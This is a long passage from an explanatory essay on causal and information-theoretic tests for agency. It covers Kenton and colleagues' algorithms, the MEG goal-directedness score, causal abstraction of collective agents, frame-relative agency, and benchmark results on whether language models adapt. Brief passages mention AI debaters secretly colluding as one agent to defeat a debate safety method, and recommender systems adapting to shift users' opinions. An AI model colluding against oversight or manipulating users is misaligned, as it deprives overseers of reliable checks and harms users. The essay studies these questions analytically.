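The first of two algorithms tests each ordered pair of variables by varying the first while holding the variables outside the pair fixed. If the second changes under any setting of those variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, three ordinary ones and three rules, so the algorithm checks 30 ordered pairs. It then applies the two cutting tests to each arrow between rules and marks the terminal ones.

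The second algorithm identifies the agents. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points into its rule, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its rule. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and every other variable is a chance variable. For the mouse, the algorithm correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

Theorem 1 of *Discovering Agents* concerns a system that really does contain agents with decisions and utilities. It says that the two algorithms together will recover the correct graph, including which decisions belong to which agent, under five assumptions:

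1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one of each. (Two agents that share a goal break this.)
2. Agents find out about every change of rule and respond in the best possible way in every situation.
3. Agents never switch between equally good policies without a reason.
4. Only decisions have rules that terminal arrows point into.
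5. The experimenter can replace any variable's rule with any deterministic function of its causes.

These conditions are demanding. The second excludes agents that make mistakes, and the fifth is realistic mainly for software. The fourth in effect assumes that only decisions adapt the way decisions do, so the theorem can't show that everything that passes the test should be called an agent. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions, under which the method still finds a decision but may also label other things as decisions. Roughly, the graph has to include something the agent cares about, and the changes have to reach the agent and make a different policy worthwhile.

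MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* is theoretical and gives only a yes or no answer. They propose measuring how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. A mouse with two options scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese. This measure is easier to calculate, but it describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. They suggest that interventions might be needed to separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

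### Thermostats and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. A thermostat looks more like an agent than a rock does, since it responds to the temperature. But if somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. The combined system passes because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring.

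They apply the same test to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn more reward. The training process passes because it would produce a different policy if the environment rewarded different actions. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so by itself it generally isn't an agent.

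Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important point about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is plausible, but it makes the boundary much wider. The rock would also count as an agent if a plumber had picked it from a pile because it fitted the pipe, and so would a calculator together with its manufacturer. For M, the agent would include the company that trained it, a wider boundary than any considered so far.

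If we leave the creation process out, M looks like a frozen policy, because using it doesn't change the weights set in training. But M can read in its prompt that something has changed and act differently. It is unclear whether this is a new policy or the old policy responding to new input. MacDermott and colleagues raise the same problem with the example of a mouse that sees the cheese before it moves. The algorithm finds an agent only if the cheese's position is treated as a mechanism variable, because the mouse's rule then changes from "go right" to "go left". If the position is an ordinary variable, the rule is always "go to the cheese" and nothing adapts. They object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism.

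Repeated rounds give a partial answer. Once we decide what counts as a round, anything the system has learned from earlier rounds can count as adaptation. M might then pass even though it is frozen, as long as something carries what it learned from one round to the next.

### A web page that changes its scoring

Suppose the web page returns a score with each update, 1 if it accepts M's total and 0 if it doesn't, and M's instructions are to keep the score high. At first the page accepts totals in dollars. M sends a list of invoices to the calculator, gets back 240, posts 240 and scores 1. Then the experimenter changes the page so it accepts only totals in cents. Now 240 scores 0, and 24,000 would score 1.

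The calculator still returns 240 for the same invoices, because the page's scoring doesn't affect how it adds, and the notes file still stores whatever it receives. M may start posting 24,000, but only if it gets information about the change. If the page's replies include the score, M can detect that something is wrong and try another format. If the experimenter removes the score and tells M nothing, M will go on posting 240, and the test won't distinguish it from the rock. A negative result can therefore mean either that a part can't adapt or that it had no information about the change.

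If M does switch, the arrow from the scoring rule to M's rule is terminal. Nothing else depends on the score, so it has no effects to cut, and M would have no reason to change the format if the page gave the same score whatever M posted. The algorithms would label M's post a decision and the score a utility.

Each run of M starts blank, so without the notes in N, M would have to rediscover the new format every day. If M writes in N that the page takes amounts in cents, it can post 24,000 at the first attempt the next morning. If the experimenter wipes N overnight, M starts again with 240. Over many runs, M and N adapt together, which supports drawing the agent's boundary around both.

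But the page can again replace the notes, as it could with yesterday's total, if it displays past entries and their scores. N itself does not adapt, since its rule is always to store what it receives.

### Parts that decide and parts that don't

The test excludes the calculator and the web page for the same reason it excludes the rock, which is that they don't change their rules when the consequences change. It separates parts that decide from parts that don't, which is different from separating a self from its tools, because many parts of an agent don't decide anything. The gizzard stones in Clark's reply to Hohwy, for example, would also fail the test.

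The arrows between rules contain some information about tools. If M learns that the calculator's sums now come out ten too high, it will subtract ten before posting the total, so there is an arrow from the calculator's rule to M's. Reprogramming an unrelated computer has no such effect, so the arrows improve on an ordinary blanket around M.

The ice also has an arrow into the mouse's rule, but we wouldn't call the ice its tool. A visitor who regularly changed the total on the page would likewise have an arrow into M's rule. These arrows mark anything an agent has to take into account, whether it helps or hinders. Requiring tools to improve the agent's results would not exclude the ice, which meets that condition whenever p is below 0.5 and the mouse uses the slide to reach the cheese. The utility label distinguishes the page's score from the calculator, but only by identifying the score as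 what M is trying to raise.

The test would treat the calculator differently if the calculator could adapt. If a second language model did the sums instead and learned to report them in whatever format earned M a better score, the test would classify that model as making its own decisions. The second model's goals and the level of description would then determine whether it belonged to M's agent or to a larger one of the kind that *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines.

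### Whether language models adapt

All of this assumes that M responds when the consequences of its actions change. Real language models do this unevenly, and many experiments on the subject test something slightly different.

Some studies change the model's instructions. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,835 task sequences in which the goal shifts during a conversation, and it measures, among other things, how long an agent takes to recover. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, switched simulated traders between maximising profit and minimising emissions, and found that the goals the models stated at the end generally matched their behaviour. But following a new instruction is weak evidence of agency in the causal sense, because a thermostat also gets a new target when someone turns its dial, and it fails the causal test.

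*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a closer match from psychology. It tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychological experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials the odds swapped, and Centaur had to discover this from its own results, much as M has to discover the new scoring rule. Some of the 32 runs, each with a different random seed, showed no reversal effect. Centaur fails the test on those runs and passes on others, which is awkward for a definition that gives only a yes or no.

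Models can do better when the change is visible to them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids shown in full as text. They rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal. A fixed list of moves would have failed on the changed grids, but the model did about as well as before, with no statistically significant difference on any of their measures.

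Arghal and colleagues also ran something close to a cutting test. In one grid the model needed a key to open a door, and it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another they removed the door, so the key had no use. An agent that wants the key only as a means should ignore it, and the model mostly did, but it picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67.3% of the time. They interpret this as a bias towards the key. If they are right, GPT-OSS-20B violates the third assumption of Theorem 1, because a useless object changes its choice between equally good routes. An experimenter applying the algorithms to this model might therefore draw arrows that don't reflect anything it is trying to achieve.

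Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, changed only the stated consequences of success. They inferred the preferences of seven models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Each task had two prompts. In one, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high if its entry won, and in the other, the sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked low. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

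| Comparison | How often the first entry won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have produced better work. What the models express when they choose between outcomes doesn't seem to work as a utility when they write. Harmful consequences did lead to worse entries, and this is the only result in the table that suggests adaptation to consequences, but the models could also have been reacting to unpleasant words in the prompt. One could test this by telling the model that the sponsor will pick the winner at random, so that the quality of its entry no longer affects the outcome.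 If the model is adapting to consequences, the effect should disappear.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) approached the same issue by estimating what models can do on small subtasks, then checking whether they use those abilities fully on a larger task. Most models did not, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. Such models don't respond as well as they can, which counts against the second assumption of Theorem 1.

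Changes to tools are the most directly relevant to the example system. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let coding agents work on a task for a while, then saved everything, including the files and the history. Each agent continued from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change that mattered to the task but left it solvable. They tested 17 systems on 120 scenarios, with nine possible moments for the change. All 17 did worse after a change. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of the disturbed ones.

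Scores depended heavily on the type of change. When a user edited the code, Kimi-K3 scored 63.50% on a measure that normally requires success in both continuations. When a tool or login session changed so that earlier ways of calling it stopped working, every system scored 0%. An example of such a change would be a calculator that suddenly required sums in a different format. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) also reports weak results with tools, averaging 21% for "API distrust" and 45% for "API aversion" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another).

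These systems may respond to changes in their tools even when they fail *SWE-Shift*, which gives credit only if the result passes every check. Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm, by contrast, draws an arrow if behaviour changes at all. In one case, an agent responded to a change, though not well. It used a function that a collaborator had added, then deleted it while fixing the original problem. Its work passed all 39 original tests but failed the check that the function was still there. An agent may also fail because it never noticed the change, or because it noticed but couldn't use what it knew. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found the second problem in open-weight models, which often failed to act on new meanings given in the prompt even when their internal states encoded them. Leading reasoning models had only limited success.

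Finally, Huang and colleagues tested whole products. GPT-6 Astra ran inside OpenAI's Codex app, which has its own harness (the software that runs a model's loop, manages its context and executes its tool calls). If the harness fails to pass on an error message, the model can't adapt to it, and if the harness refreshes a list of tools automatically, the model may not need to adapt. The scores therefore measure the model and its harness together. To separate their contributions, one would have to run the same model in several harnesses and make the same change in each.

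## How the causal verdict changes with the choice of variables

The causal test starts from a list of variables that somebody has to choose. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have meaning only relative to that list. If the list leaves out a utility, the algorithms label its parents, the variables that directly influence it, as utilities instead. If the list leaves out a decision, the algorithms label its children as decisions.

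In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint influences the thermometer built from it, and the thermometer influences whether the reading is correct.

| Variables on the list | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

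If people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer draws a different blueprint, so the algorithms label the blueprint a decision. Someone who leaves the blueprint out of the model sees only that different thermometers get made, and concludes that the thermometer is the decision. Kenton and colleagues say the two results are consistent because "the rule for the thermometer" means something different in each model. When the model includes the blueprint, the phrase means how blueprints are turned into thermometers, which hasn't changed, but without the blueprint it means which thermometers get made, which has.

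All three results are reasonable for thermometers, but the same effect is harder to accept in the example system. Suppose an analyst records only the figure on the web page and the score. When the experimenter changes the scoring from dollars to cents, the figure changes, so the algorithms label the figure a decision. The page now looks like the agent, although it only displays what it receives. Adding M to the recorded variables corrects this.

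Leaving out the notes also changes the result. Kenton and colleagues turn many rounds of learning into a single graph by dropping the variables from earlier rounds, which replaces a path through those variables with a direct arrow. In the example system, the new scoring affects tomorrow's M through today's score and the notes in N. If the analyst drops both, a direct arrow runs from the page's rule to M's rule, and M appears to adapt without its notes.

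### Two agents or one in an actor-critic system

Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward R. The actor's objective is to maximise Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's objective is to maximise −(R − Y)², which is highest when Y equals R.

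If an experimenter changes how actions affect the state, the critic revises its predictions. But if the experimenter holds those predictions fixed, the actor doesn't change its behaviour, because its objective depends only on them. The algorithms therefore identify two agents, and neither has the reward itself as its objective.

If the only variables are the action, the state and the reward, there is one agent, which acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues call this an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. It is also more useful for some safety questions. In the more detailed description, the actor and the critic are separate agents that jointly influence the state, and the existing methods for working out what a single agent has an incentive to influence don't apply to a graph with two agents.

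An analyst can choose the variables in a graph, but not the labels that follow from them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised the case of a graph that includes the critic but treats the actor as a mere mechanism. That graph implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which is wrong in any practical sense. The algorithms rule out this graph because the actor's rule adapts to the critic's, so the actor's choice has to be labelled a decision.

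### A shared goal and a merged variable

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The human and the robot each make two decisions, and the robot learns about the preferences only by watching what the human does. Because both have the same utility, terminal arrows connect all four decisions to it, and the algorithms count the human and the robot as one agent.

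Kenton and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, which their theorem's assumptions exclude. They think the arrows between the rules are correct and the error occurs when the algorithm groups decisions into agents. One possible remedy is to look for loops, where the best rule for one decision depends on the rule for another and vice versa. Roughly speaking, such loops don't occur within a single agent that remembers enough about its earlier choices. The current algorithms would count M and a second language model as one agent if the second model replaced the calculator and shared M's goal.

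Merging variables can have a similar effect without any error in the algorithms. If someone models M and C as a single variable, "the assistant", that variable adapts to the new scoring and counts as a decision. The calculator is then inside the agent, although it would fail the test by itself. Splitting a variable can do the reverse. If someone splits M into a part that reads the invoices and a part that chooses the currency, perhaps only the second part adapts to the scoring. The part that reads would then fall outside the agent, along with the calculator.

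Kenton and colleagues advise that each variable should represent something we are concerned with, that we should know how to measure and set it, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. The last condition rules out, for example, treating a total in dollars and the same total in cents as separate variables. But M and C satisfy the advice whether they are kept as two variables or combined into one. Kenton and colleagues say that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms find agents at all, and they leave a fuller treatment to future work.

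### Whether the rules belong in the model

An analyst must also decide which variables count as rules. MacDermott and colleagues consider this choice arbitrary, because an analyst can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only in the version that has them.

An example in *Discovering Agents* suggests that the two drawings can reveal different things. A recommender system chooses articles to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Earlier researchers had concluded from an ordinary causal graph that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues answer that this depends on how the makers built the user model. If they trained it on past clicks, a change in how people react to the articles will change its predictions, and so change what the system recommends. The system is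 then adapting to its own influence on people. The ordinary graph is the same however the makers built the user model, and only the arrows between rules show the difference.

### A score for goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose for how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour needs no mechanism variables. It is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a utility function U, it compares the system's actual policy π with a set of model policies. For every average utility the system could achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it. The set therefore covers competent and incompetent pursuit of the goal, and assumes as little as possible about everything else. The score is

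MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ],

where the maximum is over the model policies π*, the average E is over what the system actually does, and the sum is over its decisions. For each decision, d is the chosen option, s is what the system sees and n is the number of options. The second term subtracts the accuracy of guessing at random.

When there is only one decision, a model policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to

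exp(β × expected utility of the option),

where β measures how strongly it favours better options. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. If β is ln 2, the model policy goes to the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which is the best available match. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is the 0.19 mentioned earlier, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores one bit.

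A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour is unrelated to the cheese. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

When the utility function is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over all utility functions of some chosen target variables. MacDermott and colleagues calculated scores for known and unknown utility functions in a small grid world, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the known-goal score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour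 better than the real one did.

### What the score takes as given

Somebody still has to propose which variables are decisions and which are targets, and MacDermott and colleagues say the goal-directedness score is "highly dependent" on that choice. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score for its own outputs. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. The score can also be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable that a system's behaviour is directed towards.

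The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides the variables. Suppose M always posts the right total out of 1,000 possible figures. M scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for correctness if the analyst records the figure, but one bit if the analyst records only whether the total was right.

If the calculator always returns the right one of 1,000 possible sums, it also scores about 10 bits for correctness, ten times the mouse's highest possible score. Unlike the causal test, a score based only on what a system does can't show that the calculator never changes its rule.

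The score also depends on how much time a system spends in each situation. Two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores because that move leads them into different situations.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) objects to the assumption that other agents' decisions don't affect an agent's utility. If one mouse sees another moving away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other mouse is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. A model that leaves out this reasoning will predict the first mouse's behaviour badly, and so will give an inaccurate measure of its goal-directedness.

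### When a coarse model is faithful to a fine one

Kenton and colleagues called both descriptions of the actor-critic system accurate but didn't prove it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, gives a proof and a general test of whether a coarse model is faithful to a fine one.

The test needs three things:

- An alignment, which assigns each coarse variable one or more fine variables. No fine variable can belong to two coarse ones, but some can be left out.
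- A value map τ, which translates the values of the fine variables into values of the coarse ones.
- An intervention map ω, which translates changes to the fine rules into changes to the coarse rules.

The coarse model is a "mechanized abstraction" of the fine one if, for every change y that ω covers,

P(τ(fine variables) after y) = P(coarse variables after ω(y)).

Making a change in the fine model and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as summarising the change and then making it in the coarse model. The two models must also agree when nobody changes anything. The abstraction is "strong" if every possible change to a coarse rule corresponds to some change in the fine model.

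For the actor-critic system, suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 with probability 0.9. The chance of a reward is 0.6 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. The critic's predictions are then

action 0: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20
action 1: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55,

so the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent that maximised reward directly would make the same choice both times. This holds for any probabilities, since the critic's best prediction is always the expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model.

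But the alignment leaves out the critic. If somebody tampers with the critic so that it always recommends action 0, the actor will choose action 0 whatever the rewards are. The coarse model cannot represent this change, since it is faithful only for changes to the variables it keeps.

### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a variable whose rule is a rational response, by some stated standard, to every combination of the other variables' rules. The usual standard is best response, maximising expected utility given what everything else does. This definition alone would count even a rock as an agent, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that is indifferent between all outcomes. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it responds differently to the same observations under at least two settings of the other rules. A group is a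 collective agent if a faithful coarse model represents it as a single agent of this kind.

In this framework, utility is a function of the variables, not a variable itself. The paper's example is two agents, one who wants more bicycles in the world and one who wants fewer. If each agent's utility were a separate variable, the two variables would be linked logically rather than causally. Treating utility as a function also means that an analyst can't omit it by accident, as long as the list of variables includes whatever the agent cares about.

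A shared goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. Suppose a second language model replaces the calculator, and each model chooses its unit solely to maximize the page's score. The score is 1 if both work in dollars, 2 if both work in cents, and 0 if they differ. (The paper uses the same numbers for two unnamed agents.) If both currently work in dollars, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick cents. The one-agent model isn't a faithful abstraction because it predicts only cents, while the two-agent model also allows dollars.

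If each model instead reasons as a "first mover", assuming that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick cents and the pair counts as one agent. This approach draws finer distinctions than the algorithms that merged the human and the robot in the assistance game, because it depends on how the members of a group reason as well as what they want.

The paper also proves that a group of fine variables can't be a non-trivial agent if the coarse model is a strong abstraction, every variable in the group has a fixed rule, and the coarse model keeps every distinction between the inputs the group receives. This is because the group then has a fixed rule too.

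The condition about inputs is needed because a coarse model can make a fixed rule seem to change. If the model records only that the calculator received a sum, and not which sum, then larger invoices will raise the calculator's typical answer while the recorded input stays the same.

In the example system, the notes, the calculator and the page all have fixed rules, so no combination of them can be a non-trivial agent without M. This result is sensible, but the proposition doesn't apply to groups that include M, as all four candidate lines do. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this can help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate could fail if the systems secretly acted as one agent. This proposition couldn't rule out collusion between debaters that adapt to each other, because their rules aren't fixed.

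### Countries as agents

The framework can also measure how closely a group resembles one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and was harmed by the world's total pollution. The researchers reduced some citizens' preference for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate citizens' preferences into a country's, and tested it on 500 others.

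| Voting method | Error of the five-agent model | Error if one predicts no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (payments make honesty worthwhile) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The five-agent model was expected to do well under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, because the countries' preferences then have exactly the form the model assumes. Its success with the median vote was not guaranteed, so it is better evidence that treating a country as an agent can be useful. The model's failure when a random citizen decides is harder to interpret, because the large error partly reflects chance. No model that predicts a single level can do well when the outcome depends on a lottery.

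### Agreement without a privileged level

Causal abstraction shows that descriptions at different levels can both be correct. The actor-critic system contains two agents at one level and one agent at another, and a precise relation connects the two descriptions. This relation is a little like the conversion rule for a passenger's speed, but speeds convert in both directions, while here one can go only from the fine model to the coarse one. One can't recover the critic from a model that contains only actions, states and rewards. A coarse description can also be wrong, as it is for two models that get stuck in dollars.

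The analyst also has considerable freedom in choosing the intervention map, because Jørgensen and colleagues place few restrictions on it and say that any others should come from the context. Suppose M adapts to new scoring only when the page's reply includes the score. The analyst can then represent M as an agent that always adapts, but only if the map leaves out scoring changes that come without a visible score.

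The framework doesn't choose among levels. The paper notes that if minds are made up of smaller agents, as some have argued, there is "no privileged level of abstraction" at which to locate agency. In the example system, all four lines give faithful models as long as M responds to changes as well as it can. If the page starts to require cents, M posts 24,000 in the fine model, and so does the merged assistant, whether it includes the notes, the calculator or both. One could even merge M with the figure on the page, as long as the score stays a separate variable.

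The four models differ in which changes they can represent. Changing a merged variable's rule means specifying the rules of all its parts at once, so a model that merges M and C can't represent a fault in the calculator separately. A tester who wants to know what M does when the calculator's sums come out ten too high needs a model that keeps C separate from M. Any of the four models can show what happens when the page's scoring changes.

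## The argument that agency is relative to a frame

The causal test depends on a list of variables, and Abel and colleagues argue that agency in general depends on choices of this kind. In their view, nobody can measure a system's agency without first making several decisions about how to look at it, which together they call a reference frame. They start from a definition of agency that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues published in 2009. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

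1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to those goals.
2. To find the boundary, somebody has to choose what counts as inside.
3. To find the source of an action, somebody has to choose a set of causal variables.
4. To find goals, somebody has to choose a standard for what counts as meaningfully pursuing one.
5. To find adaptation, somebody has to choose which changes in behaviour count.
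6. Therefore, any measurement of a system's agency is relative to these choices.

Without a standard for what counts as a goal, one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Adaptation needs a standard too. The calculator C gives different answers to different sums, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule that produces the output counts.

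Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

### Moving the boundary inside one learner

The choice of boundary may seem different from the other choices, because it determines which system we are asking about. A suitcase weighs more with its contents than without them, but that doesn't make weight a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. They also cite reinforcement learning research showing that important quantities can change when the boundary moves, even if the system stays the same.

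Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from images of the screen. The program shrinks each image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of its environment, and the program does the same thing either way. The line could also run through the network, so that only its last few layers belong to the agent. At the opposite extreme, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the agent's input is the whole memory of the simulated game, including its random-number generator. (Abel and colleagues describe the generator as something the agent's boundary could include, but in Jiang's paper it is part of the game.)

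Jiang's smallest example has two screens, A and B, which appear equally often. The only possible action earns a reward of 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. The learner can't tell the screens apart, so it predicts a reward of 0.5 for both. If whatever hides the difference is part of the agent, the environment has two states, each with a fixed reward. If it is part of the environment, there is only one state, and the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

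The optimal value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman error measures how far a prediction f, for a state s and action a, is from what the next step should bring:

f(s, a) − E[ r + γ max f(s′, a′) ].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Each game in the example lasts one step, so γ is zero and the error is the prediction minus the state's average reward.

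| Quantity | Two states | One state |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 1 for A, 0 for B | 0.5 |
| Average squared Bellman error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reward that a standard theorem guarantees | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average squared error on the data | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The theorem subtracts a penalty when the learner's predictions can't match the optimal values. With two states, the penalty is 2√0.25 = 1, so the guaranteed reward is −0.5, which is below the game's lowest possible reward.

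When there is more than one action, the best policy can change too. Suppose the page W accepts totals in dollars on half of all days and in cents on the other half. Each evening it shows the next day's unit, and M writes this in the notes. A program shortens the notes before M reads them the next morning, and it always removes that line. M posts once a day and has to guess the unit, so its average score is 0.5. If the shortening program is part of the environment, M does as well as any agent could with the same input. If the program is part of the agent, the agent's input includes the unit, and the best possible score is 1, twice what the system achieves.

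Jiang shows that this can matter when one program learns by imitating another. Suppose a player's early moves set the probability, between one half and one, that a coin lands heads, and the player then calls the toss. An expert that can read the random-number generator always calls correctly, so it has no reason to make good early moves. Its demonstrations are useless to a learner that can't read the generator and needs to make heads as likely as possible.

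### What stays the same

The average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because one can measure it by running the policy and averaging the rewards. The same is true of the error on the data. Many learning algorithms use only quantities like these, so they behave the same way wherever one draws the boundary. Jiang's main example, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly fits its predictions to observed rewards plus its earlier predictions for the next step. Once the set of possible predictions is fixed, the result doesn't depend on the boundary.

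Monte Carlo tree search is an exception. It chooses an action by returning to the current state many times and trying different continuations. If an engineer restores the game's whole memory, the random-number generator repeats itself and each action always has the same outcome. If the engineer instead replays the same screens and actions, chance events can turn out differently. The program's behaviour may differ between the two cases because the engineer has done two different things, whereas merely redescribing the system would not change its behaviour.

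These results suggest that average reward and error on the data are features of the working system, while optimal value and Bellman error also depend on how someone sets up the problem. No amount of ordinary data can reveal the Bellman error of a single prediction, because both versions of the two-screen game produce the same data. This is a good reason not to treat the error as a property of the learner alone. But anyone who uses the one-state description will calculate an error of zero, so the error isn't a matter of taste.

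The best average reward among the policies a system can actually carry out also stays the same when the boundary moves, because each policy's average reward is fixed. If the program that shortens the notes can't be changed, that best average is 0.5, and M achieves it whichever side of the boundary the program is on. Jiang's revised analysis similarly compares a learner with what its own set of predictions allows. Definitions that require agents to respond as well as possible could also consider only the policies an agent can carry out.

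However, a quantity that is the same for every boundary can't be used to decide which boundary is right. Average reward is such a quantity, so although it is a real feature of the example system, it gives no reason to put the notes inside the agent rather than outside. Jiang's results therefore support the claim that the boundary is a choice. They don't show that whether a system is an agent changes with that choice, since none of the quantities in the table measures agency.

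### Relative and arbitrary

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices in a frame "arbitrary". This could mean that nothing about the system forces the choice, or that there is no good reason to prefer any option. Their examples support the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it. For example, somebody has to decide whether to include the faulty disk in a model of the notes and the page, but records of damaged files can give a good reason to include it. Abel and colleagues seem to leave room for such reasons, since they call for research into how to choose a frame.

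Even a truly arbitrary choice need not make the result arbitrary, as the example of the passenger's speed illustrates. If a train moves at speed u relative to the platform, then at everyday speeds someone moving at speed v relative to the platform moves at

v′ = v − u

relative to the train. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the platform. The difference between the passenger's speed and the train's speed is 5 km/h in both frames.

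Only parts of a frame for agency have anything like this conversion rule. The maps between causal models work in only one direction, and Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting between standards for goals or between boundaries.

*How Do Causes Depend on Us*, a philosophical paper about causation, distinguishes two kinds of claim. Some have a hidden parameter that the context fills in, as "the passenger is moving" does when nobody mentions the platform. Others describe facts that make no reference to people, but facts about people explain why they care about these claims and not about many others with an equal basis in the world. The paper calls this second case pragmatic dependence, and the choice among the example system's four blankets seems to be an instance of it.

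*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) likewise uses measures of agency that depend on what counts as outside, which coarse labels count as objects, how far ahead one looks, and how the system maintains itself. The paper says this is "not an arbitrary observer effect", because these choices are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only under matching choices. We can then say that M is more of an agent than the calculator under given choices, even if neither has a score that holds under all of them.

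The most useful invariants would be results that hold in every reasonable frame. The premises about frames don't rule these out, because Abel and colleagues claim only that the choice of variables changes the answer in some cases and that the standard for adaptation changes it for many systems. One candidate is the earlier result that the notes, the calculator and the page can't form a non-trivial agent without M. Within its conditions, that result doesn't depend on a particular level of detail, but it does require counting only a change of rule as adaptation. Anyone who counts every change in output as adaptation will reject it, so we still need a way to decide which frames are reasonable.

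### Choosing a frame by how well it predicts

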